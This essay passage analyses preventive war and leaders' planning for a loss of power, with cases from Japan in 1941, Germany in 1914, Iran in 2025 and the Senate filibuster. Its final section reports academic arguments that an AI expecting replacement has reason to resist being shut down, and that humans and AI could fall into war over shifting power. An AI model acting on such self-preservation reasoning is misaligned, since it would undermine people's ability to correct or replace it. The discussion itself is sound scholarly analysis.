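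Interest rates are also an unreliable measure of how patient states are. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) extended Lemke's study of major powers between 1816 and 1992 and found that higher interest on government debt makes war more likely. If high interest simply reflected impatience, Powell's model would predict fewer preventive wars. The paper also found that an unlikely but extreme shift in power is more dangerous than a likelier, milder one, so a researcher who records only the average expected change may miss the states with the most reason to fight.

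Lebow's *The Past and Future of War* classifies wars since 1648 by motive and concludes that rising and leading powers fought mainly for standing, and seldom for security or material gain. It finds no support for power transition theory or for rationalist theories of war. But assigning each war a main motive can hide a fear of decline that contributed along with other motives. Levy knows of no war that this preventive motive would have been sufficient to cause by itself, and he prefers to treat it as one cause of a war rather than as a type of war.

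### Japan before and after the oil embargo

Unlike indexes of power, records of private meetings can show what leaders expected. Historians have unusually complete records of Japan's decision to fight the United States in 1941. Quek used notes from July to December of that year, covering four imperial conferences, which approved the main national decisions, and the liaison conferences, where ministers and military chiefs settled their differences.

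The American oil embargo took effect on 1 August. Japan depended on imported oil, so its leaders suddenly had to expect a steep decline in their ability to fight. Quek compared the arguments they made before and after this change.

The imperial conference on 2 July dealt mainly with the war in China, a Japanese sphere of influence in Asia, and whether to fight the Soviet Union. The leaders accepted that their plans might lead to war with Britain and the United States and agreed to prepare for it, but they wanted to avoid it. The foreign minister thought war was unlikely if Japan was careful. Nobody presented a specific plan to attack the United States.

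By September the argument had changed. Nagano Osami, the navy's chief of staff, opened a liaison conference on 3 September by saying that Japan was getting weaker while its enemies were getting stronger. He thought Japan had a chance of winning now but feared the chance would disappear. Three days later, at the next imperial conference, the head of the planning board said liquid fuel stocks would run out by June or July of the following year, even with strict controls on civilian use. The conference set late October as a tentative deadline for completing war preparations.

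The leaders also considered whether promises would be kept, as Fearon's model requires. Briefing papers for the September conference rejected giving up part of Japan's policy in exchange for a temporary peace, because a stronger United States "is sure to demand more and more concessions on our part". In July, the president of the Privy Council had argued that nobody would call it treachery if Japan attacked the Soviet Union despite their neutrality pact, because the Soviets so often broke agreements themselves.

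At the November conference, Prime Minister Tojo Hideki said that Japan would have no oil for military use in two years. He feared that if Japan did nothing, "we would become a third-class nation after two or three years".

The embargo on Japan comes close to the test for planning, because Japan's forces were much the same in early August as in late July, while its prospects were far worse. But the embargo was also a hostile act that hurt Japan at once, so anger and a wish for revenge could have pushed its leaders towards war. The records suggest that anger was not the whole explanation, since the speakers kept returning to fuel stocks, shipbuilding and dates. The army's chief of staff also considered the weather, and wanted to finish operations in the south during the winter, when an attack on the Soviet border would be difficult for either side.

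Private records are better evidence than public speeches, but the people in them were still trying to persuade each other. An army officer took the notes, so they may lean toward military concerns. The navy had drafted the proposals debated on 3 September, and nobody would state a motive like rivalry between the services in front of the emperor. Quek acknowledges that such motives could have escaped the record. He also says he chose this case because its power shift was sharp and its records were good, so it shows that leaders can reason as the model describes, but not how often they do.

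Japan was also much weaker than the country it attacked. Levy calls this an important exception, since weaker states rarely start preventive wars, and he suggests that people take greater risks when every option looks like a loss. Powell's model offers another possible reason. Suppose a state has a 0.2 chance of winning today and expects to have none next period, with δ = 0.9 and a cost of fighting of 0.05 per period for each side. Fighting now is worth 1.5, while peace can bring at most 1.45, so attacking can be rational for a state that expects to become helpless. The margin is small, though, and if the chance of winning is really 0.19, fighting is worth 1.4 and the state should wait.

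The records contain exact forecasts of the fuel supply, but the case for victory rested largely on a quick opening campaign. Nagano expected a long war and planned to seize bases and raw materials early, then hold a strong position. This may be an example of limited foresight, in which the leaders worked out the consequences of peace more carefully than the later stages of the war.

The expected speed of decline mattered as well as its size. The leaders set a deadline for war, which left little time for diplomacy, and in November the foreign minister said an agreement was unlikely because time was short. Quek tested the effect of time pressure in a small laboratory experiment that gave players either 30 or 60 seconds before the odds changed. Bargaining ended in a fight in 88% of the games with the shorter limit and 56% of those with the longer one. The difference was no longer statistically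 significant when he substituted later rounds from one of the sessions, so he treats it as only a hint. If time pressure does cause negotiations to fail, some wars that look like calculated attacks may have started partly because negotiators ran out of time.

### What Germany's leaders said before 1914

The German evidence is harder to interpret. Levy reports that military leaders were confident of beating Russia alone for years to come, but feared that by 1917 they might be unable to beat Russia and France together. Russia was due to finish reforming its army and modernising its railways by then. Following the historian Fritz Fischer, Levy holds that German leaders wanted a war to stop Russia's rise and insisted on letting Russia mobilise first so that it would take the blame. This account fits a preventive motive, but it also means that the leaders' public statements in July 1914, which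 presented the war as defence against a Russian attack, are weak evidence of why they acted.

Some of the private evidence is also open to dispute. Gottlieb von Jagow, the foreign secretary, recalled that Helmuth von Moltke, the army's chief of staff, had urged him in the spring of 1914 to bring about a war before Russia finished arming. But Jagow wrote this down later, when Germans were arguing about who was responsible for the war. The diary of Kurt Riezler, an aide to the chancellor, describes the chancellor's dread of Russia's growth. Historians have questioned whether Riezler rewrote the entries for July 1914, which survive on loose sheets, unlike the rest of the diary.

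Moltke had made much the same argument at an earlier meeting, in December 1912, when he told the Kaiser that war was unavoidable and that the sooner it came, the better. The head of the navy wanted to wait another year and a half, and Germany did not go to war. A historian working backwards from the war of 1914 might take this meeting as the start of a plan.

German generals had been making this argument for decades. In 1887 they pressed for a war against Russia, and Chancellor Otto von Bismarck refused. Bismarck once said that no government that thought war inevitable would be so foolish as to let its enemy choose the moment, but he also said that "preventive war is like suicide for fear of death". The two remarks can be reconciled, because the first assumes that war is coming anyway and the second warns against assuming it. However, the choice between war now and war later leaves out the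 declining state in Fearon's model, which attacks to avoid a worse peace.

Fear of Russia probably made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, as Fearon argued. It is harder to explain why the same fear had not led to war earlier. The assassination at Sarajevo gave Germany's ally Austria a reason to confront Serbia, and the German government a crisis in which Russia might back down or look like the aggressor. The expectation of decline may explain how Germany used this opportunity, but not why it arose.

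### Declining states that waited

Britain and France could have fought Germany in 1936, when Hitler sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland and German rearmament was far from complete. They waited until 1939 and fought a stronger enemy. Levy, drawing on his work with Norrin Ripsman, says that the British expected Germany's lead to be temporary. On this reading, appeasement was a plan to get through the most dangerous years while Britain rearmed.

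The bargaining models suggest that this plan needed a further assumption. Suppose a state and its rival are equally likely to win a war today, the rival's chance will rise to 0.8 next period, and the odds will then become equal again. As before, δ is 0.9 and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.05 per period. While the rival is ahead, it can expect 7.5 from fighting but at most 5.95 from peace, even if the other state concedes everything it can, so the rival will attack before its advantage disappears. If the first state foresees this, it compares 4.5 from fighting today with at most 2.35 from waiting. If the shift to 0.8 were permanent, waiting would be worth up to 3.25.

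In this model, a temporary shift is more dangerous than a lasting one. Waiting made sense for Britain only if its leaders thought that Germany could be satisfied in the meantime, or that it couldn't win quickly enough to exploit its lead. Those beliefs were wrong, but Britain's leaders could have planned ahead and still misjudged Germany.

British leaders had other reasons for waiting in 1936. Levy describes Scott Silverstone's argument that they doubted whether even a successful attack would solve their problem. A preventive war might have divided opinion at home and produced a peace that Germans and others would regard as illegitimate. If Silverstone is right, the leaders were considering what would follow the war, which the models leave out by assuming that victory settles everything permanently.

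The United States faced a similar choice when the Soviet Union began to develop nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Council's *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* quotes President Truman, who called preventive wars "weapons of dictators". It also cites NSC-68, a 1950 policy paper, which said that many Americans would find the idea repugnant. NSC-68 is better evidence of what officials believed, because it was secret at the time. But it also said that an atomic attack alone probably would not make the Soviet government surrender. Moral objections and a poor chance of success were both reasons to wait, so the decision doesn't show which was decisive.

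*Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) went further and claimed that no democracy had ever started a preventive war. Levy thinks this claim is too strong but finds it plausible that democracies are less likely to start one. He notes that elected leaders face the political consequences of a war fought now and can leave the consequences of delay to their successors. Kocher, in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, classifies the 2003 American invasion of Iraq as a preventive war.

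David Edelstein gives a more general explanation for waiting in *Over the Horizon* (2017). He argues that leaders usually care more about the near future and can't know what a rising state will want once it is strong. They therefore trade and cooperate with it for the immediate benefits until the threat becomes closer or clearer. These two reasons for waiting have different implications for whether leaders plan. A leader who discounts the distant future will do little even about a certain threat, while a patient leader who is unsure of a rival's intentions may wait to learn more and would act sooner if the evidence improved.

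Treistman, in *The Preemptive Paradox*, offers a simpler reason why leading powers so rarely attack rising ones, which is that they worry more about rivals that can already hurt them. A state with several rivals may therefore seem to ignore a future threat when it is dealing with a more urgent one. When Britain allied with Japan in 1902, for example, Japan was growing quickly, but Britain was more concerned about Russia.

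The best documented cases of preventive reasoning involve dangers that leaders expected soon. In 1941 Japan's fuel was due to run out within a year, and in 1914 Germany's generals were worried about 1917. These records are good evidence that some governments plan for a loss of power one to three years away. They aren't evidence of planning thirty years ahead, which Edelstein's argument suggests most governments won't do.

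### Iraq in 2003 and Iran in 2025

Nuclear programmes create the kind of sudden shift in power that is most dangerous in the models, but they are also easy to hide. *When do power shifts lead to war* explains why this can lead to attacks on states that have no programme. If a state's rivals could see everything it did, they would attack as soon as it tried to build a bomb, so it wouldn't try. When it can hide its work, it may be tempted to finish a weapon before they find out. Its rivals know this, so they may attack on suspicion.

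The more effective preventive attacks on nuclear programmes are, the fewer states will risk a secret programme, and the more often the target will turn out to be innocent. Iraq in 2003 fits this pattern, since investigators found no active nuclear weapons programme after the invasion. The invasion could still have been a response to an expected shift in power, because the motive depends on what leaders believed. American leaders' speeches can't establish whether they expected that shift as firmly as they said.

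Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and military sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Kocher had written years earlier that a war to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons would be preventive. Israel's defence minister called the attack pre-emptive, which suggests that Iran was about to strike. But Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Iran could produce a nuclear weapon within a year, perhaps within months. This is a future shift in power, so the stated reason was preventive by the definitions used here.

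American officials had disagreed about how close the danger from Iran was. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the intelligence agencies did not believe Iran was building a nuclear weapon. President Trump said in June that she was wrong. Whatever Iran intended, its capability was a reason to worry. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency, it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the level needed for a weapon.

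Iran was also unusually weak at the time of the attack. Israel had badly damaged Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and had struck Iranian air defences the year before. Israel may have acted because it expected Iran to become stronger, because attacking had become easier and less risky, or both. In public, Israeli leaders emphasised the first reason. To separate the two, historians will need to know whether Israel would have attacked an equally weak Iran that had no prospect of a bomb. Records of Israeli leaders' private discussions may eventually help answer that.

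Iran fired missiles at Israel throughout the fighting and at an American base in Qatar on 23 June, and a ceasefire began the next day. Trump said the strikes had obliterated the nuclear sites. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said a few days later that Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. In July Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency, which made its remaining uranium harder to track. Levy argues that a limited strike may not be worth the risk if the target can rebuild within a few years. If Grossi was right, the attack delayed the shift in power, and Israel and the United States would face the same decision again with less information about Iran's uranium.

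## Politicians who expect to lose office

If people in power plan for losing it, their planning should be easiest to see around elections. A government may face a dangerous rising rival only once in a generation, but it faces voters every few years. It usually knows roughly when the next election will be, polls give it some idea of the result, and its successor will probably want different policies. Researchers can also compare hundreds of governments that differ in how likely they are to lose.

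### Leaving a debt to a successor

A government can constrain its successor by borrowing, because taxes that go towards repaying old loans can't pay for anything new.

Suppose one party cares only about defence and the other only about welfare. Taxes bring in 10 each term, and the party in office can borrow without interest and leave the next government to repay. The defence party is in office, and its satisfaction in each term is the square root of what the state spends on defence. If it is sure to win the next election, it borrows nothing, because spending 10 in each term is better than any uneven split. If it has an even chance of losing, it borrows 6, spends 16 now and leaves only 4 for the next term. It minds the later cuts only if it wins, since otherwise they fall on welfare. In a 1990 model by Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini based on this reasoning, left-wing and right-wing governments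 both borrow more when they are more likely to lose.

*Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit* (Persson and Svensson, 1989) models parties that disagree about how much the state should spend in total. Suppose a conservative government wants spending of 10 next term and expects its successor to choose 14. If it cuts taxes now and leaves a debt of 4, and the successor covers half of that by spending less, spending will be 12. But taxes will be too low now and too high later, which does more economic damage than steady taxes. The government borrows for this purpose only if it cares more about restraining its successor than about that damage. A left-wing government has the opposite incentive. If it raises taxes and pays off debt, a conservative successor will owe less and so will spend more.

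Pettersson Lidbom (2000), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Strategic Use of Debt*, tested both models on 277 Swedish municipalities between 1974 and 1994. The municipalities had the right to borrow and all held elections at the same time every three years, and most of their governments were clearly left-wing or right-wing. Four earlier studies had found no systematic evidence of strategic borrowing. Pettersson Lidbom blames their data, because the United States has had few national elections and rich countries' political systems differ greatly from one another.

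Nobody had recorded how likely each government thought it was to lose. Pettersson Lidbom first substituted whether the government actually lost, then corrected for the error in that measure by using how often power had changed hands in the same municipality. Power had never changed hands in 117 municipalities and had changed hands at least three times in 90. The estimates control for inherited debt, income, population and the proportions of young and old people. The table compares a government certain to lose with one certain to stay.

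| | Right-wing government | Left-wing government |
|---|---|---|
| Alesina and Tabellini's prediction | More debt | More debt |
| Persson and Svensson's prediction | More debt | Less debt |
| Pettersson Lidbom's estimate | 15% more | 11% less |

Pettersson Lidbom found that left-wing governments reduced debt before an expected defeat. Buying votes with borrowed money in close elections wouldn't explain this, because both sides would then have borrowed more. Persson and Svensson had predicted the reduction, the more surprising half of the result, years earlier.

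But governments in these municipalities differed in how much power they currently had, as well as in their chances of keeping it. Where power never changed hands, they had won 62% of the vote on average, compared with less than 54% where it changed three times or more. A government with a slim majority may have to compromise with its opponents. That could lead a right-wing government to spend and borrow more than it wants, and a left-wing one to spend and borrow less, even if neither is thinking about the next term.

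Pettersson Lidbom partly answers this with a companion study of changes within each municipality. Right-wing governments increased debt in election years by about 12% if they went on to lose and 6% if they won. Left-wing governments increased it by 1.5% if they lost and 7.2% if they won. Lasting differences between places can't explain this pattern, but voters' reactions to the debt might. Conservative voters may have punished their own side for borrowing, in which case the debt helped cause the defeat.

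### Which parties insulate their policies

De Figueiredo's model predicts that parties which seldom govern will insulate their policies, whereas Moe attributed insulation to uncertainty about keeping power. The history of American state governments offers a way to compare the two views. In *Endogenous Budget Institutions and Political Insulation*, de Figueiredo (2001) asks why 43 of the 50 states give their governors an item veto, the power to strike single items out of a spending bill. State legislatures generally proposed the item veto themselves, although it takes power away from whichever party controls the legislature.

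A party that wants low spending and rarely controls the legislature has good reason to make this sacrifice. The veto will block some of its own favourite projects in the few years when it governs, but will restrain its opponents the rest of the time. If a party usually governs, the veto would mainly restrain that party's own spending.

De Figueiredo used records from 1865 to 1994 and judged each party's prospects by how often it had controlled both houses in the previous three sessions. He counted the Democrats as the fiscal conservatives up to 1912 and the Republicans after that, because he found that Republican legislatures spent more in the earlier period. The table shows the estimated chance that a legislature would adopt the veto if one party had a large enough majority to propose it.

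| Party's past record in the legislature | Conservatives in control | Liberals in control |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 6% | 1% |
| Average | 3% | 1% |
| Strong | 2% | 2% |

Among conservatives, the weakest parties insulated most. If uncertainty alone led parties to insulate, those with middling records should have done it most, since they had the most reason to be unsure of the next election. But the evidence is limited. The sample contains fewer than 30 adoptions, and the effect of weakness is only marginally significant (p = 0.05 or 0.07 in one-sided tests, depending on the version).

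Another possible explanation is that a conservative party that usually loses wins a large majority only when voters are angry about spending, and would then want an item veto whatever its future prospects. De Figueiredo found that states were no more likely to adopt the veto after their spending rose, which counts against this explanation. The main result also held when he measured a party's prospects by later elections instead of earlier ones.

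A second test concerns administrative procedure acts, which set out how government agencies must make rules and so make it harder for a later government to use the agencies to change policy. De Figueiredo and Vanden Bergh (2004), in *The Political Economy of State-Level Administrative Procedure Acts*, found that states were more likely to pass one when Democrats expected their control to be temporary, and also when Democrats with very large majorities faced a Republican governor. In the second case, the governor already ran the agencies, so Democrats had an immediate reason to restrict them. Both motives seem to have mattered, but only for Democrats, perhaps because they had created more of the programmes that agencies run.

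Other researchers doubt that politicians' foresight is the main cause. Acs and Ruder (2011), in *Administrative Procedure Acts as a Mechanism of Political Control*, question whether these acts passed because politicians wanted to lock in policy. Holburn and Vanden Bergh (2006) object that the research on insulation overlooks what interest groups demand. If a lobby plans ahead and offers its support in return for lasting protection, a politician can insulate a policy to win that support without looking beyond the next election.

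De Figueiredo doesn't think insulation is common. He expects it only in political systems where many actors can block a new law, and he concludes that electoral competition is not a main cause of inefficient government agencies.

### Courts as insurance

Independent judges constrain the governing party, but they also protect the party that is out of office. Suppose that without them a party gets a payoff of 1 for each term it governs and 0 for each term it doesn't, and that with them it gets 0.8 when it governs and 0.4 when it doesn't. It is then better off with independent judges if it expects to govern less than two-thirds of the time.

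The law professor J. Mark Ramseyer argued in 1994 that politicians who expect to lose office have a reason to leave judges alone. He compared the United States, where both parties expected to lose some elections and largely left federal judges alone, with Japan, where the Liberal Democratic Party governed without a break from 1955 to 1993. Japanese judges who ruled against the government on sensitive questions tended to get worse postings. Ramseyer added that politicians must also expect elections to continue, because a party that will never return to office gains little from a tradition of leaving judges alone.

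In *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003), Tom Ginsburg described strong courts as insurance against losing office, which politicians take out when they write a constitution. Of the three Asian democracies he compared, South Korea, where no party could count on winning after 1987, created the strongest constitutional court. Taiwan and Mongolia, where one party was dominant, set tighter limits on theirs. In 2004, F. Andrew Hanssen reported a similar pattern among American states. States where the parties were closely matched and far apart on policy tended to choose judges by methods that gave the judges more independence.

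A government can ignore a court or replace its judges, so the insurance also depends on the next government's restraint. Matthew Stephenson modelled this in 2003 as a repeated game between two parties. In the model, both parties obey the court if they are patient, dislike risk and have similar chances of winning, and if the judges' rulings are moderate enough for both to tolerate. He also found that judges were more independent in countries with more political competition.

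That correlation doesn't show that politicians were planning for defeat. Where power is evenly divided, a government may lack the votes to punish a judge. Competition would then protect courts by limiting what politicians can do today, even if nobody thought about the next election.

In some countries, political competition has made courts less independent. Maria Popova studied Russia and Ukraine around 2000 and found that Ukrainian courts were more subservient in politically sensitive cases, although Ukraine's elections were more competitive. She argues that insecure leaders have the most to gain from a favourable ruling now. They may know that they could lose office, and may pressure judges to prevent it.

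A party that expects to lose may also prefer loyal judges to independent ones. In October 2015, shortly before an election in Poland, the outgoing majority chose five new members of the Constitutional Tribunal, including two for seats that would become vacant only in the next parliament's term. The Law and Justice party won the election, refused to accept any of the five and filled the seats with its own choices. It lost office in 2023, and the Tribunal then obstructed its successor. After losing the election of 1800, the American Federalists similarly created 16 judgeships and filled them before leaving office. Thomas Jefferson's party abolished the posts in 1802.

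### The Senate filibuster

In the United States Senate, ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the 100 votes, so 41 senators can block a bill by refusing to end debate, a tactic called the filibuster. Mesa (2026) explains in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* that a simple majority can override the rule by voting for a new precedent, a step known as the nuclear option. Each majority must therefore choose between getting more of what it wants now and keeping a protection it will want when it is in the minority. A party in de Figueiredo's two-party truce is in much the same position.

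In January 2013 the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, made a handshake deal with the Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, that preserved the filibuster. According to Talking Points Memo's *Requiem For The Filibuster*, Reid changed his mind as Republicans kept blocking President Obama's nominees. That autumn they blocked three nominees to an important appeals court in Washington. On 21 November the Democrats voted 52–48 to let a simple majority end debate on all nominees except those to the Supreme Court.

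McConnell told them that they would regret it, "and you may regret it a lot sooner than you think" (Louisville Public Media, 2013). In a speech that June, he had warned that if the majority changed the rule for nominations, "the next majority will do it for everything" (quoted in Roll Call, *McConnell in 2013*, 2014).

The Democrats had considered this danger. TheBlaze's *11 times dems were conveniently for the nuclear option* quotes Chuck Schumer, then one of Reid's deputies, as saying that he preferred the risk of majority rule to continued obstruction, whichever party was in power. Talking Points Memo reported that Democrats widely believed McConnell would abolish the filibuster anyway if Republicans won the Senate and met the same obstruction. If restraint would gain it nothing later, even a far-sighted party should have confirmed its judges while it could.

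That forecast was half right. Republicans won the Senate in 2014 and the presidency in 2016. On 6 April 2017, they extended the Democrats' change to Supreme Court nominations (Congressional Research Service, *Senate Proceedings Establishing Majority Cloture for Supreme Court Nominations*, 2017). They kept the 60-vote rule for legislation, even though President Trump wanted them to end it.

Both parties gained from the new rules for nominees. Obama got his three judges. Trump appointed 234 federal judges in his first term and Joe Biden then appointed 235, so the change doesn't seem to have favoured either side in the lower courts. Republicans gained more on the Supreme Court, where Trump appointed three justices in his first term, none of whom received 60 votes, and Biden appointed one. The Democrats had left the Supreme Court rule alone, so Republicans had to change it themselves in 2017,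 using the method the Democrats had shown them.

Democrats expressed regret soon after Trump's election. Senator Chris Coons said on television that he was sorry about the 2013 change because the filibuster would have been a "terrific speed bump" for Trump's nominees, a remark quoted on The Rush Limbaugh Show. Schumer said he had argued privately for keeping the 60-vote rule for cabinet posts, according to the Washington Free Beacon. In February 2017 the Senate confirmed Betsy DeVos as education secretary by 51 votes to 50.

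In 2017 Coons and the Republican Susan Collins organised a letter defending the legislative filibuster, which 61 senators from both parties signed. By January 2022 the Democrats had a narrow majority again, and Coons was among the 48 Democrats who voted to weaken the filibuster so that they could pass a voting rights bill. The other two Democrats, Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema, sided with the Republicans, and the change failed.

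### The dispute of 2025 and 2026

After returning to office in 2025, Trump pressed Senate Republicans to end the filibuster, mainly so they could pass the SAVE America Act, an elections bill. Their leader, John Thune, replied that he didn't have the votes. Senator John Curtis wrote that if any party ended the rule, its agenda would face "guaranteed death come the next majority", as Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026) reported. Another Republican, Kevin Cramer, said that 25 or 30 of his colleagues shared his opposition to the change but wouldn't say so in public.

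On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, with 56 seats in the new Senate. Republicans will keep their majorities until early January. They have the same power to pass laws as they had in October, but they now know they are about to lose it. Few real events match the test for planning set out at the start so closely.

Senator Mike Lee argued on 1 December for ending the filibuster preventively. If the Democrats were going to end it in January, he wrote, Republicans should do so now and pass their bills "before we lose our Republican majorities in both legislative chambers". Thune had the same forecast but opposed ending the filibuster. Democrats might one day steal the car, he said, but "we're not going to hand them the keys". Twitchy's *John Thune Pleads With Democrats Not to Nuke the Filibuster* (2026) quotes both men. AMAC's *Six Weeks Left* (2026) reported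 disapprovingly that Thune had already told an interviewer that the filibuster gives the minority a voice and that "we are going to be that minority".

Lee and Thune disagree mainly about what Democrats will do. Any law that Republicans pass now would be safe until January 2029, because Trump could veto its repeal. The harm to Republicans would come later, if Democrats won the presidency and Congress in 2028 and could pass laws by simple majority. Suppose Republicans think they would then lose four times what they would gain now, and give Democrats an even chance of winning full control. Keeping the filibuster is then worthwhile for Republicans only if there is more than a 50% chance that Democrats, once in full control, would keep it too. Lee assumes they wouldn't, much as Democrats assumed of McConnell in 2013, while Thune hopes that some of them would.

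The Democrats have given mixed signals. Schumer, who remains their leader after beating Chris Van Hollen 38 to 12, said the caucus would discuss the filibuster at length, according to The New Republic's *The Bar for Chuck Schumer Was Just Raised—by Chuck Schumer*. Van Hollen wanted to end the filibuster but left the timing to his colleagues. Andy Kim called changing it a double-edged sword. Roy Cooper, a newly elected Democrat, supported the filibuster "right now because it protects us from bad legislation", according to a statement quoted in Townhall's *We All Know Dems Want to Nuke This Procedural Hurdle From Orbit* (2026). He said this while his party was still in the minority, and his reason will be weaker once it has the majority.

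### Fear of the minority, or present interest?

Senators on both sides say they are thinking of when they will be in the minority. The table shows what majorities did when their party also held the presidency and so had the most to gain from changing the rule.

| Period | Majority party | What its senators did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Democrats | Ended the 60-vote rule for most nominees |
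| April 2017 | Republicans | Ended it for Supreme Court nominees |
| 2017–2018 | Republicans | Kept it for legislation |
| January 2022 | Democrats | 48 of 50 voted to weaken it for a voting rights bill, which was too few |
| 2025 to early December 2026 | Republicans | Kept it for legislation |

Present interest explains the votes on nominees well. Each majority changed the rule far enough to confirm nominees the minority was blocking. Present interest also explains why leaders reverse themselves. In 2005, when his party had the majority, McConnell argued that judges should need only a majority vote, according to Slate's *Three quotes that explain why another Obama judicial nominee was just filibustered* (2013). Eight years later, in the minority, he defended the filibuster against Reid. Coons experienced the drawbacks of the 2013 change himself, but still voted to weaken the rule once his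 party was back in power.

But a party that looked only at the present would have ended the filibuster for legislation in 2017 or 2025. Republicans may have kept it because they feared a future Democratic majority. They also gave up less by keeping it than it might seem, because the Senate can already confirm judges and, through a special budget procedure, pass tax and spending bills by simple majority. Some senators may be glad that the filibuster spares them votes on their own president's more controversial bills. This makes Cramer's silent colleagues hard to classify, since a senator who dislikes a bill and one who fears the next majority would both keep quiet and vote against ending the filibuster.

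Senators who changed their minds provide some further evidence. Lee signed the 2017 letter defending the filibuster. His party held the Senate and the presidency then, as it did when he called for abolition, so a change in his party's status can't explain his reversal. The Democrats' vote in 2022 might explain it, because it gave him good reason to think they would end the rule themselves. He also badly wants the elections bill, which might explain the reversal too.

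John Cornyn came out in favour of abolishing the filibuster in March 2026, while he was seeking his party's nomination in Texas. After losing to a rival whom Trump endorsed, he shared Curtis's defence of the filibuster without comment. Because Cornyn is leaving the Senate, he has no reason to fear serving in the minority, so this looks more like a response to the end of primary pressure than like planning. Steve Daines, another retiring Republican, is sponsoring a package of reforms that would keep the 60-vote rule for most bills. He may be thinking of his party's future, or he may just value the Senate's traditions.

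John Fetterman, a Democrat, campaigned in 2022 to end the filibuster and in July 2026 called that position "horribly wrong". By then his party was in the minority and the filibuster was holding up Trump's bills, so his party's immediate interest could explain the change. His vote once Democrats are in the majority will be better evidence of whether he is planning for a future loss of power.

Even then, the next two years will be a poor test. Trump can veto most of what a Democratic Congress passes, so Democrats would give up little by keeping the filibuster. If they win the presidency in 2028 and hold the Senate, they will have a full programme to pass and good reason to expect that Republicans will one day return to power. Keeping the filibuster would then require a large and immediate sacrifice, so it would be much better evidence of planning than anything they do before 2029.

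## Artificial agents: models of conflict and tests of language models

Some artificial agents may be able to prove they will keep a promise by letting opponents inspect their reasoning, which a senator who promises to keep the filibuster can't do. They may also gain power faster than any party or state has. Several writers have therefore applied the theory of shifting power to AI, and others have observed how existing AI systems behave in simulated conflicts.

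### Bargains with a rising AI

*Will AI and humanity go to war?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies the bargaining model of war to humans and AI systems with roughly human abilities. Humans can expect AI to become stronger, and a stronger AI may have no reason to keep a bargain made today.

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect this growth. AI systems improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI can help build better AI. He considers sudden gains especially dangerous because they leave less room for gradual bargaining.

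Powell's condition shows how strong the motive for a preventive attack could be. Suppose AI systems have a 0.1 chance of winning a conflict now and a 0.6 chance from the next period on. If δ = 0.9 and fighting causes each side a loss of 0.05 per period, fighting now is worth 8.5 to humans, while peace is worth at most 5.05. These numbers are only illustrative. Goldstein points out that there is no obvious way to convert an AI's test scores into a chance of victory. This is itself dangerous because the two sides may disagree about who would win.

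Some bargains would also change the balance of power. An AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker, and humans who allow it to improve itself become relatively weaker. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, since even a limited right to improve allows a limited power shift. But Chadefaux's model suggests that a limited shift can keep the peace. For example, the two sides might agree on a cap on computing power, which they could set at any level. It would be harder to check that nobody was exceeding the cap or getting more out of the same computers.

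The argument applies only to AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically and have power comparable to ours. Much weaker systems pose little threat, and much stronger ones could win with such small losses that they would have no reason to bargain. If progress is rapid, AI might therefore pass through this range of power before anyone has time to negotiate.

The model also treats humanity and AI as two unified players. Goldstein replies that AI systems wouldn't need a government to fight, only enough coordination to threaten human states, and that the conflict might resemble a civil war. But AI systems with different goals might side with different groups of humans. Humans are divided too, so a company competing with other companies may keep building stronger AI when a unified humanity that feared decline could stop.

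An AI system gains from the power of future systems only if they share its goals. If its developer plans to replace it with a system that has different goals, the present system expects to lose power, even though AI as a whole is gaining it. Both humans and the present system could then have reason to act early.

### Trade as a reason for peace

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) centers on the prospect that an AI system will be replaced. Under present law, AI systems are property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80%. The AI therefore has reason to resist, which gives humans more reason to disable it. The paper models this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by trying to disable the other.

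Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening to punish the AI would add little, because it already expects humans to switch it off. Humans also couldn't credibly promise to respect a legal right not to be switched off as AI becomes more capable. A peace contract wouldn't work either, because no one would be left to sue over a successful attack.

They propose giving AI systems the same rights as corporations to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Humans might then offer computing power in exchange for a cure for a cancer. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce and would leave both sides better off. Over time, the gains from trade could be worth far more than winning a conflict.

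This differs from the folk theorem, in which fear of retaliation keeps players cooperating. A destroyed trading partner can't retaliate, but the attacker still loses the trade. In the example above, suppose that losing trade means each side loses 0.3 per period from fighting instead of 0.05. Fighting now is then worth 6 to humans and peace can bring them up to 7.3, so a bargain is possible. If the AI later needs nothing from humans and would lose nothing by fighting, peace can bring humans at most 4.6. Humans who foresee this again have a reason to attack, even though trade is still valuable to them today.

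Salib and Goldstein think this point may be further away than many people expect. Even an AI that is better than humans at every task could gain by concentrating on what it does best and paying humans to do the rest. This principle, called comparative advantage, implies that trade can remain worthwhile, but not that trade is worth more to the AI than taking the land and energy humans use. Courts would also have to remain strong enough to enforce contracts against the AI.

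Property rights could even speed up the power shift, because an AI that earns money can buy more computing power. Dong and Huang's planned experiment on economic integration includes a similar trade-off.

### States that fear a rival's AI

AI could also change the balance of power between states. Some writers expect the first country with AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which would let it get its way in every area indefinitely. A rival that believes this has the same motive to attack as the declining state in Powell's model. Patell and Guest (2026) ask in *Demonstrating Restraint* whether the United States could reduce the risk of such an attack by convincing its rivals that it would not use AI to threaten their survival.

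Patell and Guest think such an advantage may not be possible, partly because the leading country would have to prevent disastrous retaliation. But a rival may still attack if it believes the advantage is possible. It may also count a private company's successes as gains for the American state, as Chinese military researchers did with AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program.

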